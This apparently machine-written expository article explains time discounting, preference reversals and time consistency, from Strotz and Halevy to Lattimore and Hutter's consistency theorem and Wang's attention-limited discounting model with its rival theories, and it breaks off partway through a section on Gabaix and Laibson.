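# Attention-limited discounting and time-inconsistent preferences in learned AI agents

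## Discounting, preference reversals and time consistency

Time discounting means valuing a reward less the later it arrives. Wang (2025), in *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting*, attributes it partly to limited attention. A decision maker has to divide attention among all the moments being considered, and gives little weight to those that get little attention. Does this kind of discounting make an agent reverse its own plans as time passes, and do reinforcement-learning agents or language models discount this way? If so, the reversals could make an agent less likely to keep its commitments and less willing to accept human oversight.

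### Three discount functions

A discount function sets how much weight a reward gets at each delay. To value a plan, an agent multiplies each reward by its weight and adds up the results. Paul Samuelson introduced this scheme in 1937 and stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary, as Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) point out in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*.

Under exponential discounting, a reward t periods away has weight δ^t, where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9 per day, each further day of delay takes away a tenth of the reward's remaining weight, whether that day comes tomorrow or next year. Reinforcement learning uses the same rule, with γ in place of δ.

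Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward at delay t a weight of 1/(1+kt), where k sets how steep the curve is. With k = 1 and time in days, putting a reward off until tomorrow halves its weight, while moving it from the tenth day to the eleventh reduces it by only a twelfth. Psychologists proposed curves of this shape to fit experiments on animals and later applied them to people, as Laibson recounts in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). The discount rate, the proportional speed at which the weight falls, is a constant log(1/δ) for the exponential curve, while for the hyperbolic curve it is k/(1+kt), which shrinks as the delay grows.

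Exact hyperbolas are awkward to calculate with, so economists mostly use the quasi-hyperbolic function instead, which gives successive periods weights of 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and Laibson applied it to one person's choices over a lifetime. *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* (Rasmusen, 2008) uses β = 0.8 and δ = 0.96 per year, which gives weights of 1, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.71. Delaying a reward from the present to next year reduces its weight by 23 per cent, and each further year of delay reduces it by another 4 per cent. A β below 1 is the usual way to represent present bias, the extra weight that the present gets over all later dates.

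### Sixteen on Tuesday or thirty on Wednesday

Miller and Yampolskiy give an example of how hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference. An agent weights rewards by 1/(1+t), with t in days. On Monday, it knows that on Tuesday it will have to choose between 16 units of money that day and 30 units on Wednesday. On Monday the 16 is one day away and worth 16/2 = 8, while the 30 is two days away and worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent plans to wait. On Tuesday the 16 is immediate and worth 16, while the 30 is one day away and worth 30/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16.

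The amounts, the dates and the agent's information did not change between the two days. A change in ranking caused only by the passage of time is a preference reversal. The standard test for it uses a pair like this one, with a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one.

An exponential discounter never reverses its preference on such a pair. If the sooner reward is X and the later one is Y, the agent prefers X on Monday when δX > δ²Y. Dividing both sides by δ gives X > δY, which is the condition for preferring X on Tuesday. For rewards of 16 and 30, the agent is indifferent at δ = 16/30, or about 0.53. On both days, it prefers the 30 if its δ is higher than this and the 16 if its δ is lower. A very impatient agent with δ = 0.3 still keeps to its plan, since it values the options at 4.8 and 2.7 on Monday and at 16 and 9 on Tuesday. Rasmusen rightly insists that impatience is different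 from inconsistency.

Whether the quasi-hyperbolic agent reverses its preference depends on the discount parameters and the rewards. On Monday both rewards lie in the future, so β multiplies both and cancels out, and the agent discounts Wednesday's reward relative to Tuesday's by δ. On Tuesday β applies only to Wednesday's reward, so the relative discount factor becomes βδ. The agent reverses if the ratio of Tuesday's reward to Wednesday's, 16/30, falls between these two factors. It does with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.96, but with Rasmusen's β of 0.8 the agent prefers to wait on both days. A biased agent can therefore keep many of its plans, but it will break those in which the two options are close.

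Reversals can leave an agent worse off than if it had never started. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes an agent with the same 1/(1+t) weights that can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise at the next step for −16, and receive 30 at the step after. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which beats the 0 from going home, so the agent buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent goes home. It has paid for a membership it does not use, the outcome it ranked last at the start. This agent is naive, meaning that it does not foresee its reversals. A sophisticated agent would foresee that it would not exercise, and so would not buy the membership.

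### Delay and date

The hyperbolic shape of a discount function does not by itself cause preference reversals. Strotz (1956) opened the subject with *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, which separated two reasons for giving a future pleasure a particular weight. Champagne on 26 September may get its weight from how many weeks away it is, or from the fact that 26 September is one's birthday. A weight based on distance changes as the day approaches, while a weight based on the date stays the same.

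If the same 1/(1+t) curve is fixed to the calendar, so that t always counts days from the first Monday, then Tuesday has weight 1/2 and Wednesday 1/3, whatever day the agent does the calculation. On Tuesday the agent still values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it waits. The curve is still hyperbolic, but the reversal is gone, because it came from restarting the clock each morning. Rasmusen makes the same point with a parent who plans for a child's spending at a discount rate of 10 per cent until 2015 and 5 per cent for the decade after. The plan stays consistent if the rates are tied to those calendar years, but not if the parent applies 10 per cent afresh each year to the next seven years.

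### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, turned this distinction into three properties that a good deal of earlier work had run together.

An agent's preferences are stationary if, on any given day, adding the same delay to both options never changes which one it prefers. They are time invariant if its ranking depends on the delays to the rewards and not on the date of the choice. Such an agent ranks "now or tomorrow" the same way on Tuesday as on Monday. Preferences are time consistent if the agent's ranking of rewards with fixed calendar dates stays the same as time passes. For example, an agent that on Monday prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday must still prefer it on Tuesday.

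The hyperbolic agent in the example has time invariance but not stationarity or time consistency. On that same Monday, it would choose 16 immediately over 30 the next day, because it discounts the 30 to 15, but it prefers the 30 when both payments are delayed by a day. This reversal violates stationarity. If its discount curve were fixed to calendar dates, the agent would still violate stationarity on Monday, but it would gain time consistency and lose time invariance.

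Halevy proved that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose an agent has time invariance and time consistency, and it ranks two payments on Monday. By time invariance, on Tuesday it ranks the same payments, each moved one day later, the same way. By time consistency, it already ranked those later payments this way on Monday. So delaying both payments by a day does not change its Monday ranking, which is what stationarity requires. The other two cases can be proved similarly. Stationarity and time consistency are therefore equivalent when time invariance holds, and only then can a test of one serve as a test of the other.

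Much of the evidence for inconsistency comes from questionnaires that test stationarity. A typical questionnaire asks a person, in a single sitting, to choose between $100 today and $110 in a week, and then between $100 in four weeks and $110 in five. Many people take the $100 in the first choice and the $110 in the second. This common-delay effect is not a reversal, because the person made both choices on the same day and they concern different payments. Predicting that the person will switch to the $100 after four weeks requires assuming time invariance, which means that the person would choose between "today" and "in a week" then as they do now. This assumption can fail for ordinary reasons. Someone who doubts that an experimenter will pay later may take the $100 today, but be willing to wait another week if they find in a month that the experimenter has honoured the later offer.

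Halevy tested how often judging time consistency from a single session gives the wrong answer by questioning the same people twice. Students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and between $100 in four weeks and the same range of amounts in five weeks. Four weeks later they made the second choice again, with the $100 now immediate. Of 117 students, 56 were time-consistent, meaning they demanded the same amount for waiting on both occasions. Fifteen of those 56 had violated stationarity in the first session, so they would have been classed as inconsistent on that session alone. Another 25 students had satisfied stationarity but later changed their minds. Judging from the first session alone would therefore have misclassified 40 people, about a third. The amounts moved in one-dollar steps, so some of the differences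 may be noise, but ignoring one-step differences still leaves 38 people misclassified. Halevy suspects that a shortage of cash explains some of the changes of mind, in which case they don't reflect discounting alone.

None of this means that an agent ought to satisfy stationarity. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. The birthday champagne example shows why, because a person can want champagne on the 26th and not on the 27th without disagreeing with their later self.

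### Which discount rules are consistent

Strotz asked which discount rules would let a person keep to a plan while free to revise it at any moment. In his model, a person has a fixed stock to consume over time and weights each date by its distance from the present. Under the best plan, a little extra consumption has the same discounted benefit at every date, so its undiscounted benefit must rise at the same proportional rate as the weight falls. When the person later reconsiders, each remaining date is closer and so sits at an earlier point on the discount curve. The old plan remains best only if the curve falls at the same proportional rate at that earlier point. For this to hold at every date and every moment of review, the rate must be constant, which is true only of an exponential curve. Strotz called this the harmony case and gave the example that the relative importance of 1957 and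 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

The result covers only rules that depend on delay, that is, rules that restart. Extending it to other rules took a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the agent observes the current state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to its next action. The value function gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onward under a given policy, and an optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds in any state. The discount factor γ, usually a constant chosen by the designer, corresponds to δ. Because γ^t shrinks by the same proportion at every step, the value of a state is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the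 next state. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on this shortcut.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the agent use a different list of weights at every age. Write d^k for the list, or discount vector, that it uses at time k, and d^k_t for the weight that this vector puts on a reward arriving at time t. The family of vectors is time-consistent if, in every possible environment, an agent that plans with an earlier vector and one that plans with a later vector would choose the same action in any situation that both have still to face. Lattimore and Hutter proved that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a number α_k such that

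d^k_t = α_k · d^1_t for all t ≥ k.

The discount vector used at any date must be a positive multiple of the initial vector over the remaining periods. A negative multiple would reverse the ranking.

One direction of the proof follows because multiplying the value of every plan by the same positive number leaves the best plan unchanged. The other direction uses an environment with a single choice, between a reward r₁ at time t₁ and a reward r₂ at a later time t₂. The amounts are set so that the agent is indifferent at time 1, which means that d^1_{t₁} · r₁ = d^1_{t₂} · r₂. A consistent agent must also be indifferent at time k. If it instead preferred one reward at time k, a small enough increase in the other reward would break the tie at time 1 without changing the preference at time k, and the two rankings would conflict. The ratio between the weights on t₁ and t₂ is therefore the same at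 time k as at time 1. The same argument applies to every pair of times, so the two vectors are proportional.

The proof also gives the range of Tuesday rewards that produce a reversal in the opening example. On Monday, the hyperbolic agent's weights for Tuesday and Wednesday are 1/2 and 1/3, so it values 30 on Wednesday as much as 20 on Tuesday. On Tuesday, the weights are 1 and 1/2, so it values 30 on Wednesday only as much as 15 on Tuesday. Any Tuesday reward between 15 and 20, such as the 16 in the example, therefore produces a reversal.

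Strotz's result is a special case. If the vector slides along with the agent, so that the weight on a given delay never changes, proportionality forces every weight to be the same multiple of the one before it, which makes the weights exponential. Skalse and Abate's statement that only exponential discounting is consistent also concerns these sliding rules. Many rules that don't slide are consistent without being exponential. For example, an agent is consistent if it counts every reward fully until some fixed final date and ignores all that come later. So is an agent that weights each date t by a power of its own age at that date, t^(−β), which makes it more far-sighted as it grows older but never brings it into conflict with its earlier plans. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from the exponential case to other sequences of weights that belong to fixed dates.

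Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how badly an agent can do with a time-inconsistent discounting rule. At each step, the agent can go up to collect a one-time reward or go right and collect nothing for now. The reward for going up grows with waiting, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, approaching 1. The agent gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and none to later steps. At the first step it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 next, and goes right, planning to go up at the second step. There it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and goes right again. It keeps postponing the reward in this way, so its total reward is zero. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 discounts the rewards at the first four steps to 0.5, 0.6, 0.61 and 0.58, so it plans to go up at the third step and does so, collecting 3/4.

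Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) reproduced this kind of procrastination in a simulation with a hyperbolic discount curve, described in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*. A planning agent could choose between a reward of 4 at every step and a reward of 1,000 for going six steps without one. At one setting of the curve, the agent planned at each of 200 steps to take the 4 once more and then set out for the 1,000. It ended with 792 points, while a patient agent earned 33,000. Exponential agents kept to their plans at every setting. However, only one of the eleven hyperbolic settings produced any reversals, and steeper curves went with more patient behaviour, the opposite of what the formula implies. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often to expect it.

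The theorem requires agreement in every possible environment, so how often an agent that fails this test actually reverses its plans depends on the environment it is in. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead use the same kind of rule as their endlessly postponing agent, yet seldom get into serious trouble, presumably because few games offer a prize that keeps improving. They also proved that slight inconsistency does little damage. The loss from later changes of plan, measured by the agent's first discount vector, is at most roughly the sum of the differences between the discount vectors it uses along the way. Rounding errors in an exponential rule therefore do little harm. For the agent that looks two steps ahead, the difference is a whole unit at every step, so the bound is too large to be useful.

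All these results assume that the weights depend only on the agent and the calendar, not on the rewards, which come from the environment. The proof relies on this assumption when it adjusts r₁ and r₂ to create a tie and then infers the ratio of the weights. In Wang's model, the weights add up to a fixed total and larger rewards get larger shares of it, so raising r₂ raises the weight on t₂ and lowers the weight on t₁. An agent considering two plans on the same Monday can therefore give Wednesday a different weight in each, so there is no single weight vector for Monday to compare with Tuesday's.

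## How limited attention can make later rewards count for less

Wang's model applies to a sequence of rewards s_0, s_1, …, s_T, one for each period from the present to period T. Any of them can be zero. Each reward has a utility u(s_t), a number for how good it would be to receive at the time. An agent that evaluates the sequence gives period t the weight

w_t = d_t · exp(u(s_t)/λ) / Σ_j d_j · exp(u(s_j)/λ),

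where the sum covers every period in the sequence. It then values the whole sequence at the weighted total Σ_t w_t · u(s_t). Wang first posted this formula in May 2025 and kept it in the revision of September 2026, which partly changes the explanation of where the weights come from.

### Dividing a fixed total

The denominator makes the weights add up to 1, which is how Wang represents a limited stock of attention. A reward received today therefore has weight 1 only if the sequence has no later periods, whereas exponential and hyperbolic discounting give it weight 1 whatever comes later. The value of a sequence in Wang's model is a weighted average of its utilities, so it can't exceed the utility of the best reward in it.

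The default discount factor d_t sets the weight a period would get before the agent sees the rewards. Wang mostly uses d_t = δ^t, so the agent starts from ordinary exponential discounting. If all the rewards are equal, the exponential terms that depend on them cancel and the default proportions remain. Only those proportions matter, so doubling every d_t changes nothing.

The term exp(u(s_t)/λ) shifts weight towards larger rewards. If two periods have the same default but the reward in one has a utility higher by λ, that period gets about 2.7 times the weight of the other. Adding the same amount to every utility does not change the weights.

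Wang interprets λ as how hard it is to move attention away from the defaults. Suppose the agent will receive a utility of 10 now and 20 in the next period, with δ = 0.9. The defaults alone would divide its attention 0.53 to 0.47. If λ is 100, attention is hard to move and the weights are 0.501 and 0.499. If λ is 10, they are 0.29 and 0.71, and if λ is 2, the later reward gets 99 per cent of the attention. Wang suggests that λ will be high when someone is confident that the defaults already express what they want.

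The table shows what happens when three more rewards, each with a utility of 10, follow the first two. It uses δ = 0.9 and λ = 10.

| Period | Utility | Default share over five periods | Weight in the two-period sequence | Weight in the five-period sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.20 | – | 0.14 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.18 | – | 0.13 |
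| 4 | 10 | 0.16 | – | 0.12 |

The agent moves nearly two-fifths of its attention on the first two periods to the three new ones. The value of the sequence drops from 17.1 to 14.3, even though the agent would receive all the original rewards and three more. An exponential discounter with the same δ would value the short sequence at 28 and the long one at 50.

Averaging also favours plans that concentrate rewards in one period. Suppose an agent has 100 units of money to spend over four periods, with u(x) = x^0.6, so each extra unit spent in a period adds less utility than the last. Spending 25 in each period is worth u(25), or 6.9, however the agent divides its attention. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 much prefers this to spending everything immediately. In Wang's model, the agent prefers to spend all 100 immediately if λ is below about 25, because the one large reward then captures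 enough attention to outweigh the three empty periods. If λ is below about 15, the agent even prefers spending everything in the last period to spreading it evenly. A low λ can therefore make an agent look either impatient or excessively patient, depending on when the large reward comes.

### A single delayed reward

The simplest case is an agent that receives nothing until period T and then a reward of utility u. An empty period has a utility of zero, and exp(0) is 1, so it enters the sum with its default weight. With d_t = δ^t, the weight on the reward is

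w_T = δ^T · exp(u/λ) / (1 + δ + … + δ^(T−1) + δ^T · exp(u/λ)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by δ^T · exp(u/λ) gives

w_T = 1 / (1 + G(T) · exp(−u/λ)), with G(T) = δ^(−1) + δ^(−2) + … + δ^(−T).

G(T) is the default weight of the whole wait relative to that of the period in which the reward arrives. A longer wait adds empty periods, which take attention away from the reward.

If δ = 1, the agent has no default preference for earlier rewards and G(T) = T, so the formula becomes the hyperbolic discount function 1/(1 + kT), with k = exp(−u/λ). All the discounting comes from dividing attention among the empty periods. Unlike in the usual hyperbolic function, k depends on the reward. With λ = 10, k is 0.37 for a utility of 10, 0.14 for 20 and 0.05 for 30, so after a wait of ten periods these rewards have weights of 0.21, 0.42 and 0.67. Economists call this greater patience about larger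 rewards the magnitude effect. Since utilities here are never negative, k cannot exceed 1. The 1/(1+t) curve in Miller and Yampolskiy's example is therefore the steepest possible when δ = 1, and it applies only to rewards of negligible size.

The value of the delayed reward is its weight times its utility, and both rise with the size of the reward. After the same ten-period wait, a reward with a utility of 10 is worth 2.1 and one with a utility of 20 is worth 8.5, about four times as much. This disproportionate gain shrinks for very large rewards, because they already receive nearly all the attention.

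When δ is below 1, the curve is no longer hyperbolic. G(T) equals (δ^(−T) − 1)/(1 − δ), which grows geometrically, so at long delays the weight falls by almost the same proportion in each period, as under exponential discounting. At short delays, the shape depends on the reward. Wang shows that the weight falls fastest at the start if u/λ is at most log(2/(1−δ)), which is about 3 when δ is 0.9. A larger reward holds most of the agent's attention at short delays and loses it at longer ones. If u/λ is 4, the weight is still 0.98 after one period and 0.89 after five. It falls most steeply at around the fourteenth period and is 0.43 by the twentieth. So with a large enough reward and an impatient default, limited attention produces a slow early decline instead of the steep early drop that economists associate with present bias.

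### Attention as a costly choice

Wang derives the formula from an optimisation problem adapted from the economists Jawwad Noor and Norio Takeoka. Their 2022 paper, *Optimal Discounting*, treats patience as the result of mental effort. A person's present self can come to care about a future self by imagining that self's situation, but this takes effort. The present self chooses how much weight to give each future date by balancing the utility that the weight adds against the effort it requires. A larger reward justifies more effort, so it gets a higher weight. This first model doesn't limit total effort, so the weight on one date doesn't affect the weight on another.

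*Constrained Optimal Discounting* (Noor and Takeoka, 2026) caps the total effort an agent can put into appreciating future rewards. Once the agent reaches the cap, it can give more weight to one future date only by giving less to another. For example, an agent might prefer $300 in period 2 to $100 today. If both options also include $200 in period 1, it may switch to the option with $100 today. The $200 takes up some of the effort that had gone into appreciating the $300, while today's $100 needs no effort and keeps its full weight. Fixed discount weights could not produce this switch, because the $200 would add the same value to both options.

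Wang caps the sum of the weights instead of the sum of the costs, and counts the present as one of the periods that share it. The present reward always keeps its full weight in Noor and Takeoka's version, while in Wang's an agent that thinks harder about the future attends less to today. The agent chooses its weights to maximise

Σ_t w_t · u(s_t) − λ · Σ_t w_t · log(w_t/d_t), subject to Σ_t w_t = 1.

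The first sum is the value of the sequence. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of shares differs from another, and λ is the penalty per unit of divergence. If the default shares add up to 1, keeping them incurs no penalty.

At the best set of weights, the agent gains nothing by moving a little attention from one period to another, so u(s_t) − λ · log(w_t/d_t) must have the same value, c, in every period. Rearranging gives w_t = d_t · exp((u(s_t) − c)/λ), and choosing c so that the weights add up to 1 gives Wang's formula. In Wang's model, the cost of attention affects how the agent chooses the weights but is not subtracted when the agent compares one sequence with another.

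The exponential in the formula comes from the logarithm in the cost. If the cost rose with the square of each weight's distance from its default, the weights would rise linearly with utility, at least until some reached zero. This cost therefore needs a separate justification, and Wang looks for one in the pattern of choices it implies.

### The axioms behind the formula

Wang proves that the weights of an optimal-discounting agent take this form exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. Two are close to standard assumptions of decision theory, such as that the agent can rank any two sequences and that its rankings are transitive. The other two, Sequential Outcome-Betweenness and Bracketing Invariance, are distinctive.

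Under Sequential Outcome-Betweenness, adding a reward to the end of a sequence produces a value between the original sequence's value and the value of the new reward alone. The two-period sequence in the table is worth 17.1. Adding only the first of the extra rewards, worth 10 by itself, lowers the value to 15.7. The axiom makes the value of a sequence a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. It is also the biggest departure from ordinary discounting, where an extra reward can only raise the value.

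Bracketing Invariance, which the 2025 version called Sequential Bracket-Independence, requires that the weight on any later reward be the same whether the agent values the first few rewards as a block or one at a time. Together with the other axioms, this implies that adding a reward at the end reduces all the earlier weights by the same proportion. In the table, the first two weights fall from 0.29 and 0.71 to 0.18 and 0.43, and the second remains about 2.4 times the first. Wang compares the axiom to the independence of irrelevant alternatives in theories of choice, under which a new option doesn't change the relative chances of choosing the old ones.

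This proportional reduction requires the weights to be exponential in utility. In the optimal-discounting problem, the weight on a period depends on the utility of its reward plus a common term that reflects how scarce attention is. A new reward makes attention scarcer and lowers the common term, which affects the existing weights as if every utility had fallen by the same amount. Since all the weights must shrink by the same proportion, a given drop in utility must reduce the weight on a large reward by the same fraction as the weight on a small one. Only an exponential function has this property. The reasoning resembles Strotz's, except that Strotz required a constant proportional fall for each step of delay and Wang requires it for each step of utility.

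The axioms make the model testable because they describe choices that an experimenter can observe. However, neither of the distinctive axioms involves attention. An agent that averaged its rewards in this way for some other reason would also satisfy them, so choices that fit the axioms would support the formula without showing that attention is the cause.

### A network that learns the weights

In the September 2026 version, Wang also describes a small spiking neural network that could arrive at these weights without solving an optimisation problem. Spiking networks model neurons that communicate through brief pulses. Each period has its own input neuron, and all the inputs connect to a single output neuron. Input i fires at random at a rate r_i, which is higher for a larger reward. Its connection to the output has strength w_i, and the starting strengths correspond to the default discount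 factors.

The connections change by Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at its two ends are active together. At each step, connection i changes by

η · (x_i − r_i) · (y − ȳ),

where x_i is 1 if the input fires and 0 if it does not, y is the activity of the output, ȳ is its average and η is a small learning rate. The network then divides every connection by their new total, so that the strengths again add up to 1. This rescaling does the work of the fixed stock of attention.

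A strong connection has more influence on the output, so its input and the output tend to be active together more often. On average, a connection therefore grows in proportion to its current strength, at a rate set by the variance of its input's firing, r_i(1 − r_i). After the rescaling, connections whose inputs vary more than the weighted average gain strength and the rest lose it. Growth of this kind compounds like interest. After τ steps, the expected strength of connection i is approximately

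w_i(0) · exp(ητ·r_i) / Σ_j w_j(0) · exp(ητ·r_j).

This matches Wang's formula if the firing rates are proportional to the utilities. The cost parameter λ is then inversely proportional to ητ. After only a few learning steps, the network's weights are still near their defaults, like those of an agent that has difficulty shifting its attention. Further learning concentrates the weights on the largest rewards.

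The approximation holds only if ητr² and η²τr(1 + R)² are both much smaller than 1, where r is the highest firing rate and R is the sum of all the rates. But rewards shift attention noticeably only if ητr is around 1 or more. Meeting both requirements is possible only if the neurons fire rarely and learn slowly. For example, with a firing rate of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.01 and 20,000 steps, ητr is 2. The formula then gives a growth factor of 7.4 before rescaling, and compounding the average growth step by step gives 7.2. With a firing rate of 0.5, the same learning rate and 400 steps, ητr is again 2, but the compounded growth is only 2.7. Above a rate of 0.5, the model's central assumption fails because the variance r(1 − r) falls as the rate rises, and the largest rewards begin to lose attention to smaller ones.

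The May 2025 version explained the weights through information-maximising exploration instead of the current network. The agent begins with the belief that a sequence is worth nothing and draws noisy samples of how good each reward would be. It looks for the samples that would move its belief furthest from zero, which come from the large rewards. Wang then assumed that the agent divides its sampling by a softmax rule, a common method in reinforcement learning for favouring options that have given high rewards while still trying the others. With many samples, this rule gives the same weights as Wang's formula. The older account assumed that people sample according to an exponential, whereas in the network the exponential results from repeated proportional growth. The network is an improvement, but it shows only that a simple mechanism could produce the weights, not that brains use it.

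### Where a sequence begins and ends

All the weights depend on the evaluation window, the set of periods over which the agent divides its attention. The formula does not determine this window, and small changes to it can have large effects.

One difficulty is that the weight of a later reward in Wang's model depends on the unit of time. A reward of utility 10 that arrives in a month can be written as [0, 10], with one empty month before the reward, or as a sequence with thirty empty days before it. An exponential discounter with a monthly factor of 0.9 can convert it to a daily factor of 0.9^(1/30) and give the reward a weight of 0.9 either way. In Wang's model, with the same conversion and λ = 10, the weight is 0.71 if the agent counts in months but 0.08 if it counts in days, because each empty day takes some of the attention. Even a fully patient default, δ = 1, raises the daily weight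 only from 0.079 to 0.083.

λ would have to fall from 10 to about 2.3 to give 0.71 again, and that value would fit only rewards of this size. Estimates of δ and λ from people's choices therefore mean little without a unit of time. Wang recommends using whichever unit the participants saw, so that "£10 in 1 month" becomes [0, 10]. With this convention, the model predicts that people will discount a month more heavily when it is described as thirty days. Wang knows of no clear evidence on whether they do.

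Wang normally assumes that the sequence ends with the last positive reward, which causes a different problem. A payment of 10 today is then the sequence [10], and payments of 10 today and in each of the next two months are [10, 10, 10]. Both have an average utility of u(10), so the agent is indifferent between them, although anyone would prefer three payments to one. The same assumption makes £100 today worth more than £100 today plus £10 in a month, because the smaller payment lowers the average.

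Wang's remedy is to add the same number of empty periods to the end of every sequence. Wang reasons that someone who reads "£100 now and £10 in 1 month" also infers that nothing comes afterwards, which requires some attention to that later time. With one extra period, the choice is between [10, 0] and [10, 10, 10, 0]. The empty period takes a smaller share of attention in the longer sequence because there are more rewards to attend to. With u(x) = x^0.6, δ = 0.9 and λ = 2, the single payment is worth 3.55 and the three payments 3.84.

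This puts the options in the right order, but their values are still implausibly close. With one extra empty period, no number of payments of 10 can be worth more than u(10), which is 3.98. A single payment of 12 today, or [12, 0], is worth 4.05, so the agent would choose it over payments of 10 every month for life. Adding more empty periods reduces the problem. If the agent looks ahead indefinitely, the payment of 12 is worth 2.25 and the three payments of 10 are worth 2.91.

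The number of periods needed also varies. For the choice between £100 and £100 plus £10, Wang uses λ = 70 and keeps the other parameters the same. With no extra periods, the single payment is worth 15.8 and the pair 10.7. With three extra periods the two are almost equal, and with four the pair is worth more. Wang does not give a rule for choosing the number, so a researcher could pick whichever number produces the expected answer.

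Part of the difficulty is that each option has its own full stock of attention. Wang suggests that agents may instead divide a single stock across the options in a choice, so one sequence could have a smaller total weight than another. Noor and Takeoka also considered a shared stock but left it for later work, partly because it would be harder to analyse. A shared stock could also make the choice between two options depend on which others were available.

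Wang checked that adding one empty period preserves the model's main results for single delayed rewards, but empty periods do change how steeply the agent discounts. With a patient default and N empty periods, G(T) becomes T + N. Even an immediate reward then has a weight below 1, and the weight falls with delay along a hyperbola whose discount parameter is k/(1 + Nk) instead of k. For a reward of utility 10 with λ = 10, ten empty periods reduce this parameter from 0.37 to 0.08. An agent that looks far past its last reward can therefore appear much more patient than one that stops there, even if both have the same defaults and cost of attention.

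## Rival attention theories and the evidence from people

Dividing a fixed amount of attention among dates is only one way attention could make later rewards count for less. Attention might set the weight on each reward without any fixed total. People might instead care about all dates equally but have only an imprecise idea of what a distant reward will be worth to them, so their estimates stay close to the average. Or gathering information might take effort, so people make each decision knowing only part of what they could have found out. Some of these theories predict almost the same discount curve but differ on whether an agent that will change its mind has any reason to restrict its later choices in advance.

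### Choosing how much to care

In the 2022 model of Noor and Takeoka, an agent values a sequence of rewards x_0, …, x_T at

u(x_0) + Σ_{t≥1} D(t) · u(x_t),

using the weights D(t), each between 0 and 1, that maximise

Σ_{t≥1} [D(t) · u(x_t) − φ_t(D(t))].

Here φ_t(D) is the mental effort of giving period t a weight of D. It rises more and more steeply with D and is higher for later periods. The agent raises each weight until the extra effort equals the extra value.

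This model can produce the reversal in the opening example. Treat the 16 on Tuesday and the 30 on Wednesday as utilities, and suppose that giving a reward a weight of D takes 30D² units of effort if it is one day away and 35D² if it is two days away. On Monday, the agent gives the 16 a weight of 16/60 and the 30 a weight of 30/70. It values them at 4.3 and 12.9, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is immediate and gets full weight without effort, while the 30 gets a weight of a half and is worth 15, so the agent takes the 16. If both rewards were twice as large, the agent would keep to its plan, because the later one would be large enough to get full weight on Tuesday.

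The opposite can also happen. Suppose the costs are 20D² one day ahead and 100D² two days ahead. On Monday the agent values the 16 at 6.4 and the 30 at 4.5, so it plans to take the 16. On Tuesday it values the 30 at 22.5, more than the 16 it could take immediately, so it waits. Noor and Takeoka consider this pattern natural and point out that it often appears in experiments, though theorists mostly ignore it.

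An agent that foresees either change has a reason to bind itself. In the first example, Monday's weights make waiting worth 8.6 more than taking the 16, so a sophisticated agent would give up as much as 8.6 on Monday to remove Tuesday's choice. It might also be able to manipulate its later self. Noor and Takeoka describe an agent with two chores, each of which takes effort now and brings a benefit in the next period. The benefit from one chore may be too small for the agent to care about, while the benefit from both is large enough. The agent may then deliberately put off both chores, knowing that it will later do them together.

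The cap on total effort in Noor and Takeoka's 2026 version creates further conflicts. An agent may put off a task under a long deadline that it would do immediately under a short one. Each period without work brings a small benefit, and a longer deadline adds more of them. These benefits compete with the task's reward for the agent's limited effort. A quasi-hyperbolic agent would not delay for this reason.

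Greater mental capacity can even make a sophisticated agent save less. Suppose the agent cares about the next period much more than the one after. If its next self also has greater capacity, that self will care more about the last period and pass on more money to it than the present self wants. The present self therefore saves less, so that the next self has less to pass on. Noor and Takeoka suggest using this to test whether people are sophisticated or naive about their future choices. If people with more mental capacity save more, that would suggest naivety, while lower saving would suggest sophistication.

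Kőszegi and Szeidl's 2013 theory of focusing puts neither a cost nor a cap on attention. As Wang describes it, people give more weight to larger amounts, or to amounts further from a reference point, and paying more attention to one reward doesn't reduce attention to the others. If the reference point stays fixed, these weights depend on size and not on delay, so the passage of time alone gives the agent no reason to change its ranking or to commit itself in advance.

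The focusing theory and Wang's model both predict that people will sometimes prefer one large payment to several small ones, and Noor and Takeoka's model can produce the same preference. Experiments that find this preference therefore support weights that grow with the size of the reward, but they don't show that attention has a fixed total.

### A blurred view of later rewards

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, start from an agent that is perfectly patient but cannot tell exactly how good a future reward will be. To estimate the utility u_t of a reward at delay t, the agent imagines receiving it. This gives a signal s_t, which is correct on average but contains a random error whose variance σ_t² grows with the delay. The agent also has a prior belief that rewards of this kind have a mean utility of μ and a variance of σ_u². Its best estimate combines the two:

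μ + D(t) · (s_t − μ), with D(t) = 1/(1 + σ_t²/σ_u²).

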